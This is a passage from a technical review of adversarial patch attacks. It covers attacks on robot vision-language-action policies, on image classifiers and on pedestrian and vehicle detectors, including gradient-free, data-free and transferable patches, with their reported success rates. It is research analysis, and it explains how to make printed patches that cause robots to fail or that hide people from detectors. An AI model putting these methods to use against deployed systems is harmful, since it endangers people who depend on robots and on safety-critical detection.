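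Most of the method's added components made little measurable difference. With the real-data surrogate, the separately trained policies had a 61.5% success rate under the full attack. Removing the inner loop, the attention term or the text-mismatch term raised this only to between 62.25% and 63.5%. With 400 runs per figure, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 7 points. Removing the whole feature loss raised success to 85.75%, so that loss accounts for most of the attack's effect. Within it, the contrastive term mattered more than the absolute-change term, which measures the size of the shift that the transfer bound describes. Success rose to 70.75% without the contrastive term and to 64% without the absolute-change term.

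A single patch that works for every instruction may be harder to make when the attacker wants a particular behaviour and not just any failure. *TRAP* (2026) describes an attempt to optimise such a patch over randomly drawn instructions, which was difficult for instructions about the scene in view and much easier for unrelated ones.

### A patch made from the start of a run

Earlier white-box attacks optimised the patch on images from complete runs, but an attacker watching a robot might see only the beginning of a run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed the 2024 attacks, made patches from the first 10 to 40 frames of runs that could last 220 to 520 steps.

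The attackers place the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest in the last frame they have. They then optimise two losses. The first moves the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from its original place in the image. The second pushes the predicted movements towards whichever of 100 sampled directions of travel would bend the arm's path most sharply.

With 30 frames, OpenVLA failed in 81% of runs under the new attack, averaged over the four suites. Under the best of the 2024 objectives, given the same frames, it failed in 59%. The new attack's failure rate was also 59% with only 10 frames. OpenVLA fails in about 23.5% of LIBERO runs without any patch, so even 10 frames helped the attacker considerably.

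The attacker no longer needs to see the whole run, but still needs the model's gradients, its attention maps and the instruction. Each patch is made for one run, so the attack gives up having a single patch that works for every instruction. Making a patch takes about 50 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, which could be too slow for a short job already in progress.

The simulations also don't test a random patch at the same position. That comparison matters more than usual here because the area with the most attention is likely to contain the object the robot has to pick up. Attention-based placement beat random placement on Goal, but a plain square covering the object might have had the same advantage.

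### A patch made from action outputs alone

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker has access to gradients. The attacker can send the policy images and instructions but sees only the movements it predicts. The goal is to make the policy produce a movement the attacker has chosen, such as standing still.

The attack, called DURA, starts from an ordinary picture. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, keeps the patch looking natural while the attack changes it. At each step the attacker makes K random variations, pastes each into a set of frames, and measures how far the returned movements are from the chosen one. The estimated gradient is

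g = (c / K) × Σ_k (L_k − b) ε_k

where ε_k is the k-th random variation, L_k is its error, b is a baseline such as the average error, and c is a constant. Suppose a variation of +1 gives an error of 3 and a variation of −1 gives an error of 1. With b = 2 and c = 1, the estimate is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1. The error rises in the positive direction, so the attacker moves the patch in the negative direction.

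By default, the attack uses 100 steps with 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries per patch. With the resulting patch, OpenVLA failed in 86.0% of simulated runs, compared with 39.5% for the unoptimised picture and 23.5% with no patch. On π0-FAST, a relative of π0, the figures were 100%, 20.8% and 14.5%. The patch also increased the share of the arm's steps that matched the attacker's chosen movement, from 25% without a patch to 67% on OpenVLA.

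Han and colleagues also tested UPA-RFAS on π0-FAST, which failed in 26.0% of runs, only about 5 percentage points more than with the ordinary picture. This is further evidence that UPA-RFAS transfers poorly between families.

Another attack without gradients uses a small patterned ball. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, randomly changed all the pixels on its surface, tried the change and its opposite, and compared how badly the robot did with each. In simulation, the finished ball lowered the average success of two VLAs, π0 and RDT, by 31.2 to 39.9 points over 13 tasks. They optimised it on those same models and tasks, which took about a week on one graphics processor.

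### A patch under the object

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of tasks and policies. They made a patch using ten tasks from the Long suite and a single surrogate, FastWAM, then tested it on all four suites and on four other policies. FastWAM is a world action model, a policy that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move.

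The patch is a 25 cm square that lies flat under an object named in the instruction. During optimisation, the software computes how the square would look from both of the robot's cameras, including where objects hide it. The loss measures how far the patch shifts the policy's last internal features before it outputs a movement. These are much closer to the output than the image features UPA-RFAS uses. Liu and colleagues measured the shift with relative distance for one patch and cosine distance for another, and the two patches performed similarly.

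The cosine patch cut average success from 96–99% to 37–50% on the three unseen policies LaWAM, Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA-OFT, and from 93% to 26% on π0. UPA-RFAS, adapted to the same surrogate, size and position, cut success on π0 to 49%. Lu and colleagues had reported 86%, so the choice of surrogate and position can matter as much as the loss.

The patch's position had a large effect. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 50% of runs when Liu and colleagues put the cosine patch under the object, and in 78% to 87% when they moved it to one of three fixed places on the table. An attacker can therefore use the same pattern for any instruction, but must know which object the robot will handle to get the full effect.

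The same dependence lets the attacker choose which part of a task fails. In the six tasks that involve two movable objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from under the first object to under the second without changing its pattern, and the five policies then completed only 7 of 300 runs. In 90% of the failures, the robot had already finished its work with the first object. This test did not include a random patch, so any conspicuous square under the second object may produce part of the same effect.

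### Pattern or clutter?

Robot policies can fail just because something unfamiliar is in view, so several of the studies also tested an ordinary patch of the same size in the same place. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used random pixels as the control for EDPA, an existing patch attack. Han and colleagues used an ordinary picture, and Liu and colleagues used an unoptimised random pattern. The table compares success rates in simulation, in percent. The last column is the drop in success from the ordinary patch to the computed one, divided by the total drop. This calculation assumes that the effects of clutter and pattern add up.

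| Study | Policy and suites | No patch | Ordinary patch | Computed patch | Share of loss due to pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 91.0 | 80.0 | 9.0 | 87% |
| Wu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 94.0 | 95.0 | 20.0 | all |
| Wu and colleagues | OpenVLA, Long | 54.2 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA, all four | 76.5 | 60.5 | 14.0 | 74% |
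| Han and colleagues | π0-FAST, all four | 85.5 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 93% |
| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM, all four | 95.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 | 47% |
| Liu and colleagues | LaWAM, all four | 99.0 | 92.3 | 36.8 | 89% |
| Liu and colleagues | Cosmos Policy, all four | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 | 79% |
| Liu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, all four | 96.3 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 81% |
| Liu and colleagues | π0, all four | 93.0 | 76.3 | 26.0 | 75% |

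In most cases the pattern causes at least three quarters of the drop in performance, but the exceptions are large. On Long, a random patch lowered the original OpenVLA's score by 30 points, more than half of the total drop.

The averages also hide differences between suites. On Object, Cosmos Policy succeeded in every run with a random patch and 7% with the cosine patch, so nearly all of the damage came from the computed pattern. On Spatial, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of runs with a random patch and 58% with the relative-distance patch, so the computed pattern did no additional damage.

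Wu and colleagues also asked whether a computed patch does more than cause large errors. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on Long with the patch, removed it after about two seconds of effective attack, and let the robot continue from where it was. The robot finished the job in 36.2% of runs, compared with 95.7% after a random patch. When they instead added random errors of the same size directly to the robot's movements, it finished in 89.9% of runs, or 87.0% if the errors always pointed the same way.

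The patch therefore leads the arm into positions that are harder to recover from than those caused by equally large random errors. Wu and colleagues did not identify what makes these positions worse. No object had left the workspace, and the failed runs ended because the robot ran out of steps.

### Trials on real robots

The 2024 attacks raised the failure rate by up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot. Lu and colleagues tested a printed UPA-RFAS patch on three real tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. Nine runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

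In a demonstration by Han and colleagues, a Franka arm moving a slice of bread to a basket stopped when they put the printed patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. They give no success rate. Liu and colleagues report that both of their printed patches disrupted real manipulation, but they give no success rates in the main text either. Yang and colleagues tested their ball on a real two-armed robot and report that 81% to 82% of the effect it had in simulation carried over.

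The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues provides the clearest count. They printed an 18 cm patch, mounted it facing the camera, and ran two tasks 50 times each with and without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the study did not test a plain or random sheet of the same size. The robot ran OpenVLA, the model whose success rate fell 30 points with a random patch in simulation, so an ordinary sheet might have caused much of the drop.

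## Can a patch be made without labels or the target's own data?

An attacker who has a network's weights can make a working patch without labels or any of the photographs the network was built for. Such a patch loses little of its effect against classifiers, but it lost about a third in the one published test on a detector.

Some of the evidence comes from universal noise, which researchers learned to make without data before they tried to make patches that way. The noise in these experiments covers the whole image and, unless stated otherwise, changes each pixel by at most 10/255. Researchers usually measure its effect by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes.

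### Unlabelled images, and few of them

The network's own output on a clean image can replace the true label. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), using a loss that lowers the cosine similarity between a classifier's outputs on the clean and altered images. Their noise had an average fooling rate of 94% across five ImageNet classifiers, compared with 93% for a similar earlier attack that used true labels.

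Making the noise also took very few images. Noise made from the full ImageNet training set fooled VGG16 on 97.4% of images, compared with 96.0% for noise made from 64 unlabelled photographs and 93.5% for noise made from 32. The photographs were cropped, rotated and flipped at random, often until the main object was unrecognisable. Such changes could mislead an attack that relies on the object's label, but this loss only compares two outputs. Photographs from a single class worked almost as well as photographs from all 1,000 classes.

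### Images from another dataset

*IPG* warns that an ordinary patch becomes dependent on the images used to make it, so a patch made from the wrong images may work poorly. Labarbarie and colleagues tested this for their carpet-bombing patch, which disturbs the encoder's features. They made patches on ImageNet, Pascal VOC, and the street scenes of Cityscapes, then attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and a YOLOv2 on Pascal VOC photographs. The scores are percentages.

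| Images used to make the patch | ResNet-50, accuracy | YOLOv2, mAP | Points of mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.06 | 72.77 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.69 | 64.33 | 8.44 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.26 | 59.04 | 13.73 |
| Cityscapes | 0.48 | 63.10 | 9.67 |

The classifier got 69 of 10,000 photographs right under the patch made on ImageNet, and 26 and 48 under the two patches made on other image collections. Only one patch was made per collection, so this small difference may be due to chance.

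Patches made on other datasets reduced the detector's accuracy less. The patch made on ImageNet kept 61% of the 13.7-point drop in mAP, and the one made on Cityscapes kept 70%. Covering the corner can't explain these drops of 8 to 10 points, just as it can't explain the full drop.

The two tasks probably differ because the patch is stronger than it needs to be to fool the classifier, so losing some strength doesn't change the result. In the earlier ResNet-50 example, a 20-point lead for "dog" in four cells outweighed a 1-point lead for "cat" in the other 45. If a patch made on foreign images had only 60% of that strength, "dog" would lead by 12 points in each of those four cells, and the average over all 49 would still favour it, by (48 − 45) / 49. A detector makes a separate prediction at each location, so a weaker patch spoils fewer of them. Smaller patches, which leave the classifier partly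 working, would test this explanation.

Another possible reason is that the detector patch works through the context around objects, which differs between collections. But similarity of content can't be the only factor, or the ranking of ImageNet and Cityscapes would be easier to predict. Labarbarie and colleagues remark that the two data sources can't be too different, but they did not find the limit and tested nothing as remote as medical scans or infrared images.

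They also did not make an ordinary class-loss patch on foreign images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feature loss is what makes foreign images usable. An older result with noise suggests that it may be. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) ran an earlier attack that pushes each image across the boundary between two classes. It fooled GoogLeNet 78.5% of the time with ImageNet photographs, but only 28.2% of the time with 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes.

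The choice of training images affects attacks on encoders in a less obvious way. Lei and colleagues trained generators to make noise that pulls an image's features towards those of a chosen "threat image", and tested every pairing of three image collections. Generators trained on animal photographs made classifiers for the tiny CIFAR10 pictures predict the threat image's class 99% of the time, while generators trained on CIFAR10 succeeded 61% of the time on the animal photographs. Generators trained on STL10, the third collection, succeeded 89% of the time on the animals. Detailed photographs may be better training material than tiny ones, and an attacker is free to choose them.

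The target task can matter as much as the attacker's images. Zhou, Hu and colleagues used CIFAR10 images to make universal noise against an encoder trained with the Barlow Twins method. The noise succeeded 86% of the time on CIFAR10, 46% on STL10, and 87% on traffic signs, which look nothing like CIFAR10 images. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that switching between four attacker datasets hardly changed the success rate, but this was measured on models fine-tuned with the paper's own defence, so the result may not hold for undefended models.

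### Artificial images

An attacker with no suitable photographs can generate substitutes. Zhang and colleagues wanted images that, like photographs, have mostly similar neighbouring pixels and both coarse and fine structure. They used "jigsaw" images, artificial mosaics whose pieces vary in size. The table gives fooling rates for their noise, averaged over the same five classifiers.

| Images used to make the noise | Fooling rate (%) |
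|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 94.2 |
| Jigsaw images, varied pattern size | 84.1 |
| Jigsaw images, one pattern size | 79.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.9 |
| Flat images | 62.1 |
| Uniform random noise | 61.4 |

The jigsaw attack averages about ten percentage points lower than Zhang and colleagues' own attack with photographs. Half of that gap comes from ResNet-152, the deepest of the five networks, where the rate fell from 90.2% with photographs to 65.4% with jigsaws. Zhang and colleagues describe the jigsaw result as comparable to an attack with real data, but they compare it with an older attack that averaged 82.5%.

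### No images at all

Mopuri and colleagues had already removed the images altogether. They fed the noise δ into the network by itself and maximised

log ( ‖l₁(δ)‖₂ × ‖l₂(δ)‖₂ × … × ‖l_K(δ)‖₂ )

Here l_i(δ) is the output of layer i, and ‖·‖₂ again denotes length. The noise is meant to make many layers respond strongly to features that aren't there. When someone adds it to a photograph, these false responses should overwhelm the real ones.

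Multiplying the lengths of the layers' outputs keeps one layer from dominating. If two layers have outputs of length 100 and 2, doubling either length doubles the product. With a sum, the attack could gain far more from the first layer and would neglect the second. Mopuri and colleagues found that the product gave stronger noise.

On GoogLeNet, the fooling rate was 10% for random noise and 59% for noise this method made without images. The rate rose to 71% when the method used Gaussian noise with the mean and range of real images, and to 84% when it used real training images. The results depended heavily on the network. Without images, the rate was 86% on VGG-F, a small early network, but only 30% on ResNet-152.

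The method also worked on segmentation and depth estimation, because its loss doesn't depend on the task. On one segmentation network, using real data initially made the attack weaker. The mIoU between the outputs on clean and altered images, which is lower when the attack does more damage, was 44% for noise made without images and 55% for noise made with the Pascal VOC training set. About 65% of the pixels in that set are background, so the optimisation had relatively few objects to work on. When Mopuri and colleagues kept only images that were less than half background, the mIoU fell to 33%.

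### A patch made on a black image

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *A data independent approach to generate adversarial patches*, applied this objective to a patch. (They are not the group behind the 2023 attack on encoders.) Their patch, DiAP, maximises

E[ log ( ‖f₁(A(p, z, l, t))‖₂ × … × ‖f_K(A(p, z, l, t))‖₂ ) ]

A is the patch applicator of Brown and colleagues, E is again the average over random locations l and transformations t, z is an all-black image, and f_i is the output of layer i. Unlike the carpet-bombing attack, DiAP has no clean photograph to compare with, so it maximises the size of the features themselves.

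The tests used the same five ImageNet classifiers as Brown and colleagues, and 1,000 photographs that all five classified correctly. Patches covering 10% of the image changed the predicted class more than 90% of the time on the network used to make them, and more than 70% of the time on a network not used to make them.

They report no results for a plain square in this untargeted test, and a square of that size at a random position would cause some errors by covering the object. But covering can't explain why, with one patch made on VGG-16, the network labelled 97.1% of the images "bubble". If the patch had only hidden objects, the wrong labels should have been spread over many classes.

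To target a class of their choice, they added a second stage. They pasted the finished untargeted patch onto the black image and used the result as the background for a new patch. As in the ordinary method, the new patch maximises the probability of the chosen class, but it competes with the first patch instead of with objects in photographs. Targeted patches made with a plain black or random-noise background did much worse.

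The comparison with the ordinary patch depends on what the attacker knows:

- On a single known network, a DiAP "toaster" patch covering 10% of the image succeeded about 80% of the time. The ordinary patch, made with real photographs, did better.
- With one patch made on all five networks and tested on them, the two methods were nearly equal.
- On held-out networks, averaged over eight other target classes, DiAP succeeded 45.0% of the time and the ordinary patch 41.2%. Pasted photographs of the target class managed 5.3%.

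Zhou, Pan and colleagues suggest that vague information about the training data generalises better to an unknown network than exact examples do. But DiAP's four-point lead is small, and it may instead come from training against a rival patch that already activates the network strongly, which may be harder to override than anything in a photograph. Training on real photographs that contain the same rival patch would distinguish between these explanations. The result is good evidence that an attacker can manage without photographs, but without that test it only weakly supports the claim that using photographs makes the attack less effective.

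In the carpet-bombing paper, Labarbarie and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored making a patch on substitute data. DiAP, which came out more than a year earlier, qualifies that claim. Zhou, Pan and colleagues made its patch without any photographs, though they tested it only on classifiers.

### Newer noise, and patterns that need no network

A recent successor takes its training images from the noise itself. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) noticed that a classifier assigns different parts of a noise pattern to different classes. The network classified one whole pattern as a "safe", but crops of it as "brain coral" or "puck". They add the unfinished noise to random noise, cut out pieces, enlarge them, and train the attack to fool the network on these pieces.

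This gave an average fooling rate of 90% on the five classifiers Zhang and colleagues used. But on DeiT3, a vision transformer, the rate was only 9.5% even with full access to the weights, about what random noise achieved on the older networks. Lee and colleagues attribute the low rate to the loss, which was designed for convolutional networks. This weakness matters because most popular shared encoders are transformers, and DiAP uses a loss from the same family.

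Zhang and colleagues also tried patterns that need neither images nor a network. They added a checkerboard to every photograph, with a larger bound of 0.1, and average accuracy over eight ImageNet classifiers fell to 25%, compared with 67% for uniform random noise. The checkerboard also halved the average precision of a Faster R-CNN, from 37.0% to 18.3%, and cut the mIoU of a segmentation network from 67.4% to 20.3%. Because this checkerboard disturbs fine texture across the whole picture, one should not expect a small printed one to do the same.

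### What "no data" leaves out

A network's weights carry a lot of information about its training images, and DiAP's targeted patches show some of it. The "banana" patch seems to consist of many small bananas, and the Pembroke corgi patch shows what look like a dog's eyes and nose. The optimisation recovered these shapes from the weights, without using any pictures of bananas or corgis. "Data-free" therefore means that the attacker needs no images of their own.

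Tests on held-out networks have a related limitation. DiAP's surrogate and target networks were all trained on ImageNet. The attacker had no ImageNet photographs but had four networks trained on them. If a company trains its network on private images, the attacker may have no such surrogate.

Some methods also use images for purposes other than computing the loss. Mopuri and colleagues decided when to stop by testing the noise on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection, and their Gaussian noise used the mean of the training data. Lee and colleagues chose their settings on 1,000 ImageNet training images. Most attackers could easily meet these requirements, but an attacker without any images would have to guess the settings.

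### A target without labels

A targeted attack made without labels still needs a target class. DiAP's second stage maximises the probability of a chosen class, so it needs the classification head and its list of classes, neither of which the first stage requires.

An attacker can specify the target by showing the encoder an example image instead of naming it. Lei and colleagues do this with a threat image, making the noise separately for each picture. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses a single pattern for all pictures, made from one target image plus Gaussian noise or jigsaw images. The pattern protects photographs by making an AI image editor treat them as if they showed something else, which spoils malicious edits.

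An untargeted attack often settles on one wrong label that works for most images, though the attacker doesn't get to choose it. DiAP's "bubble" is one example. Zhang and colleagues found another: noise made without a target led VGG16 to label 90% of all images "brain coral". When they made the noise from photographs of a single class, the dominant label changed with that class.

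## Can a patch be made without the target's weights?

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can make the patch on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target, or can send images to the target and improve the patch by trial and error. Transferred patches rarely make an unknown classifier output a chosen class, but they can hide many objects from an unknown detector. Trial and error fits the patch to the actual target, but it usually takes hundreds to tens of thousands of queries, and many systems don't accept any.

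### Why a patch fits its surrogate too closely

A patch optimized by gradient exploits whatever changes the surrogate's output, including peculiarities of its weights that other networks don't share. In the 2024 paper that introduced their optimal-transport patch, Labarbarie and colleagues measured how much patches depend on the surrogate's classification head alone. They kept the encoder of Swin-T, a small vision transformer, trained a new linear head for the same ImageNet classes, and tested patches made on the original model. The new head was as accurate as the old one, but patches made with the 2017 method of Brown and colleagues lost 61.4% of their targeted success, and those made with the LaVAN method of Karmon and colleagues lost 42.6%.

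Two equally accurate heads can classify a patched image differently. Suppose cats have features near (0, 0) and dogs have features near (10, 0). Head A outputs "dog" when the sum of the two features exceeds 5, and head B outputs "dog" when the first minus the second exceeds 5. Both classify every unpatched photograph correctly because the second feature is always close to zero. A patch that moves a cat's features to (0, 8) fools head A, which computes 8, but not head B, which computes −8. A patch that moves them to (10, 0), where real dogs are, fools both.

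Whether a patch transfers also depends on the target's encoder. The carpet-bombing patch was made without the target's head, but a patch made on a ResNet-50 barely affected a ResNet-18. Training matters too. Patches made with the 2017 method on older convolutional networks succeeded 36.6% of the time on other networks in that group, but only 9.6% of the time on two ResNet-50s trained in newer ways. The older group also contains a ResNet-50, so architecture can't explain the whole difference. Labarbarie and colleagues think that newer training methods, which distort and mix the training images more heavily, make networks less sensitive to salient patches.

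All five networks Brown and colleagues used were of the older kind, so their results probably overstate how well their method would transfer today. *PatchAttack* (2020) points out that even on those networks, a patch covering less than 10% of the image and made on four of them did not fool the fifth at a high rate.

### Matching a class instead of crossing a boundary

The toy case suggests aiming for the place where the target class actually lies. An earlier noise attack by Inkawhich and colleagues did this by moving an image's features towards those of one example picture. Labarbarie and colleagues adapted the attack to patches and found that its success depended heavily on which picture they used. With Swin-T as the surrogate, three pictures of an Australian terrier gave average success rates of 8.3%, 1.7% and 0.1% on other networks.

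Their own method replaces the single example with many pictures of the target class, and compares two whole sets of features. For n patched images with features x₁ to xₙ, and n pictures of the target class with features y₁ to yₙ, the squared Wasserstein distance is

W₂² = min over σ of (1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − y_σ(i)‖²

Here σ pairs each patched image with a different picture of the target class, and the minimum is reached by the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. The general definition also covers sets of unequal size by allowing a point's weight to be split among several partners. The name "optimal transport" comes from treating the points as goods to be moved to new places at the lowest cost.

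Suppose the encoder has only one feature. Three patched images have the values 1, 2 and 6, and three pictures of the target class have 4, 5 and 9. In one dimension, the pairing with the smallest mean squared gap always matches values in order of size, so 1 goes with 4, 2 with 5, and 6 with 9. Each gap is 3, so the squared distance is (9 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 9. Pairing 1 with 9, 2 with 5, and 6 with 4 gives a mean of (64 + 9 + 4) / 3, or about 25.7.

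If the patch adds 3 to every value, the distance drops to zero. The images would now have the values 4, 5 and 9, so an attack aimed at the single value 5 would still have an average squared distance of (1 + 0 + 16) / 3, or about 5.7. It would keep pushing the three photographs toward identical features, which is hard to do with one pattern pasted into all of them. Labarbarie and colleagues prove that the two losses are the same when there is only one picture of the target class, so the feature-point method is a special case of theirs.

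Real features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where sorting no longer gives the closest overall pairing, and finding that pairing takes more and more computation as the number of images grows. The "sliced" version of the distance avoids this by drawing a random direction, reducing every feature vector to its position along that direction, and sorting and pairing the numbers as in the example. For instance, the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns the features (5, 10) into 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The method averages the squared distance over 500 such directions. With the small batches used here, slicing saved little time, and both versions took about 20 minutes per patch on an A100 graphics processor, the same as the 2017 method.

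The attack applies this loss to the last layer of the surrogate's encoder, uses EOT, and penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It never uses the head, so it should depend less on one particular head's decision boundaries. When Labarbarie and colleagues replaced the head of Swin-T, the sliced version lost 0.27% of its success and the exact version lost 5.6%.

The newer patch transfers better than the carpet-bombing patch, but it requires the attacker to know a class that the target can output, which the carpet-bombing patch did not. The attacker also needs pictures of that class. Success rose as the number of pictures increased from 1 to 900, and Labarbarie and colleagues call this dependence on data a practical limitation.

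### How far the patches transferred

Labarbarie and colleagues made every patch on a single network and tested it only on others. The tests covered nine target classes and six families of ImageNet classifiers. Each patch measured between 70 × 70 and 90 × 90 pixels, roughly 10% to 16% of the image, and lay to the side of the main object. The table gives the targeted success rate in percent, averaged over the six families.

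| Family of the surrogate | 2017 method | Feature-point method | Sliced distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | 10.22 | 4.37 | 7.60 | 11.90 |
| ResNet-50s trained in newer ways | 6.26 | 1.74 | 7.17 | 7.77 |
| EfficientNet | 15.46 | 6.25 | 10.13 | 15.24 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.59 | 7.60 | 10.76 | 9.82 |
| DeiT (transformers) | 3.37 | 13.60 | 15.01 | 16.32 |
| Swin (transformers) | 2.12 | 9.30 | 22.56 | 21.14 |

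With each method's best surrogate, optimal transport succeeds 22.56% of the time and the 2017 method 15.46%. Pasting in a picture of a real object of the target class, as a control, succeeds 1.39% of the time. Two recent methods for transferable noise, converted to patches, succeed at most 13.77% and 5.19% of the time, further evidence that results for noise don't carry over to patches.

How much the new loss helps depends on the surrogate. On older convolutional networks and EfficientNet, the 2017 method did about as well as the exact optimal transport distance and better than the sliced one. It nearly failed on ConvNeXt and the transformers, where optimal transport helped most. The new loss therefore helps mainly by making modern networks usable as surrogates.

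The averages include other models from the surrogate's family, which are easier to attack. The next table shows the results for each method's best patch by family.

| Family of the target | 2017 patch, made on EfficientNet (%) | Sliced patch, made on Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | 37.33 | 25.20 |
| ResNet-50s trained in newer ways | 10.11 | 20.21 |
| EfficientNet | 29.88 (own family) | 8.93 |
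| ConvNeXt | 2.22 | 19.54 |
| DeiT | 8.91 | 16.16 |
| Swin | 4.30 | 45.31 (own family) |

Excluding the surrogate's own family lowers the averages to 18.0% for the sliced patch and 12.6% for the 2017 patch. The sliced patch's results also vary much less between families, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's family can expect at least some success with it. The 2017 patch would work often on an old network but hardly ever on a ConvNeXt or a Swin.

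Combining surrogates did not close this gap. Labarbarie and colleagues made patches on up to four older convolutional networks at once, but this did not significantly raise success on ConvNeXt or Swin. Surrogates trained to resist adversarial noise helped more, probably because such training makes a network rely on features that many architectures share, as Lu and colleagues explain. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, the 2017 method applied to two such networks averaged 16.7% success over the six ordinary families, more than it achieved from any ordinary surrogate. But success again varied widely, from 43% on the older networks to 5% on Swin and 3% on ConvNeXt.

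Labarbarie and colleagues then printed patches aimed at "bird house", scanned them, and pasted the scans into test images. Targeted success fell from 20.0% to 12.6% for the exact distance, from 19.0% to 12.4% for the sliced one, and from 8.7% to 4.5% for the feature-point method. The 2017 patch went from 1.3% to 1.1%. (Local gradient smoothing, a defence that dampens high-contrast areas, lowered each of these results by less than half a point more.)

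They also filmed a banana, a cup and a keyboard while moving printed patches around them. The exact version made the networks output "bird house" in 29.3% of cases, the sliced version in 23.4% and the feature-point method in 9.3%, while every other method stayed below 2%. In a separate test with the cup, rotating the exact patch by 45 degrees reduced its success rate from 14.8% to about 7%. Training had rotated the patch by at most 10 degrees, so this drop is unsurprising.

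The videos are good evidence that a printed patch can steer classifiers its maker had no access to. They are weaker evidence for the size of the lead over the 2017 method, because all the patches in the scanned and filmed tests were made on Swin surrogates, where the 2017 method does badly. Labarbarie and colleagues did not film the 2017 method's EfficientNet patch, which had done far better in the digital tests.

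### Surrogates for detectors

Transfer is easier when the attacker wants to hide objects from a detector, because the detector doesn't need to output a particular wrong class and the patch can often go on the object itself. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains patches against two detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Its method, AdvAD, places the patch at the centre of each detected object and lowers the objectness and class terms of both detectors together. It adjusts how much each detector counts during training so that neither dominates. It also blanks out random squares of the patch so that the effect doesn't depend on a few pixels.

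Two of the three detectors in the main results are the surrogates, so only the third, SSD, tests transfer. Zhu and colleagues also tried other pairs of surrogates, leaving out each detector in turn. The scores are mAP on COCO, in percent.

| Surrogates | Detector left out | With a plain grey patch | With the computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD | 56.89 | 32.08 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | Faster R-CNN | 46.95 | 33.87 |
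| Faster R-CNN and SSD | YOLOv5 | 58.89 | 28.15 |

The grey patch controls for the effect of covering part of each object. On SSD, a white patch did slightly more harm than a grey one, lowering the mAP to 52.07%, so the computed pattern is responsible for at least 20 points of the drop. The attack therefore transfers to a different architecture, and the effect is much stronger than any in the classifier tests.

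It is less clear how much the second surrogate helps. The best rival patch, made on YOLOv5 alone, left SSD's score at 37.47%, 5.4 points higher than AdvAD did. On Pascal VOC the gap was 2.5 points. The adaptive weights contributed almost nothing, since SSD scored 32.18% without them. Removing the classification loss strengthened the attack on SSD, lowering its score to 30.29%. The paper gives no figures for its tests with printed patches.

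Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, used one surrogate at a time but attacked several stages of it. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for one person, and a last step called non-maximum suppression deletes every box that overlaps too much with a more confident one. Their patch, TriPatch, minimises three quantities:

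- the confidence of the boxes labelled "person";
- the overlap between these boxes and the true position of the person, weighted by confidence;
- the overlap among the most confident boxes, also weighted by confidence.

Yan and colleagues say that the third term makes boxes delete one another. But as written, the term falls when boxes overlap less, and less overlap would mean fewer boxes are deleted. The term probably helps by lowering the boxes' confidence. The second term needs the true boxes, so the method requires annotated pictures of pedestrians as well as a surrogate.

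They made patches on eight detectors and tested each patch on all eight. The scores below are mAP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, with the detector's output on clean images set as 100%, so they aren't comparable with the COCO scores above.

| Target | Patch made on the target itself | Patches made on the seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 6.2 | 5.0 to 10.9 |
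| YOLOv8 | 7.4 | 12.4 to 20.7 |
| YOLOv9 | 7.0 | 14.8 to 25.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.4 | 32.2 to 44.3 |

(The header of the results table and the text disagree about which axis shows the surrogates. The figures here follow the text. On the other reading, a patch made on YOLOv2 would beat a patch made on the target itself for every other target, which is hard to believe.)

On these figures, an attacker loses surprisingly little by not having the weights. Yan and colleagues didn't test a plain square, so some of the drop must come from covering part of the body. Probably not most of it does, because a square of random noise hid few people from YOLOv2 in tests by Thys and colleagues. The comparison with earlier methods used patches made on the target itself, so it doesn't show that TriPatch transfers better.

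Transfer between detectors is sometimes weaker. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patches built from a few flat colours on several YOLO versions and measured the drop in average precision relative to ordinary patterns in the same colours. YOLOv9e was the most resistant, with an average drop of 0.18, followed by YOLOv12n with 0.27.

### Trial and error with scores

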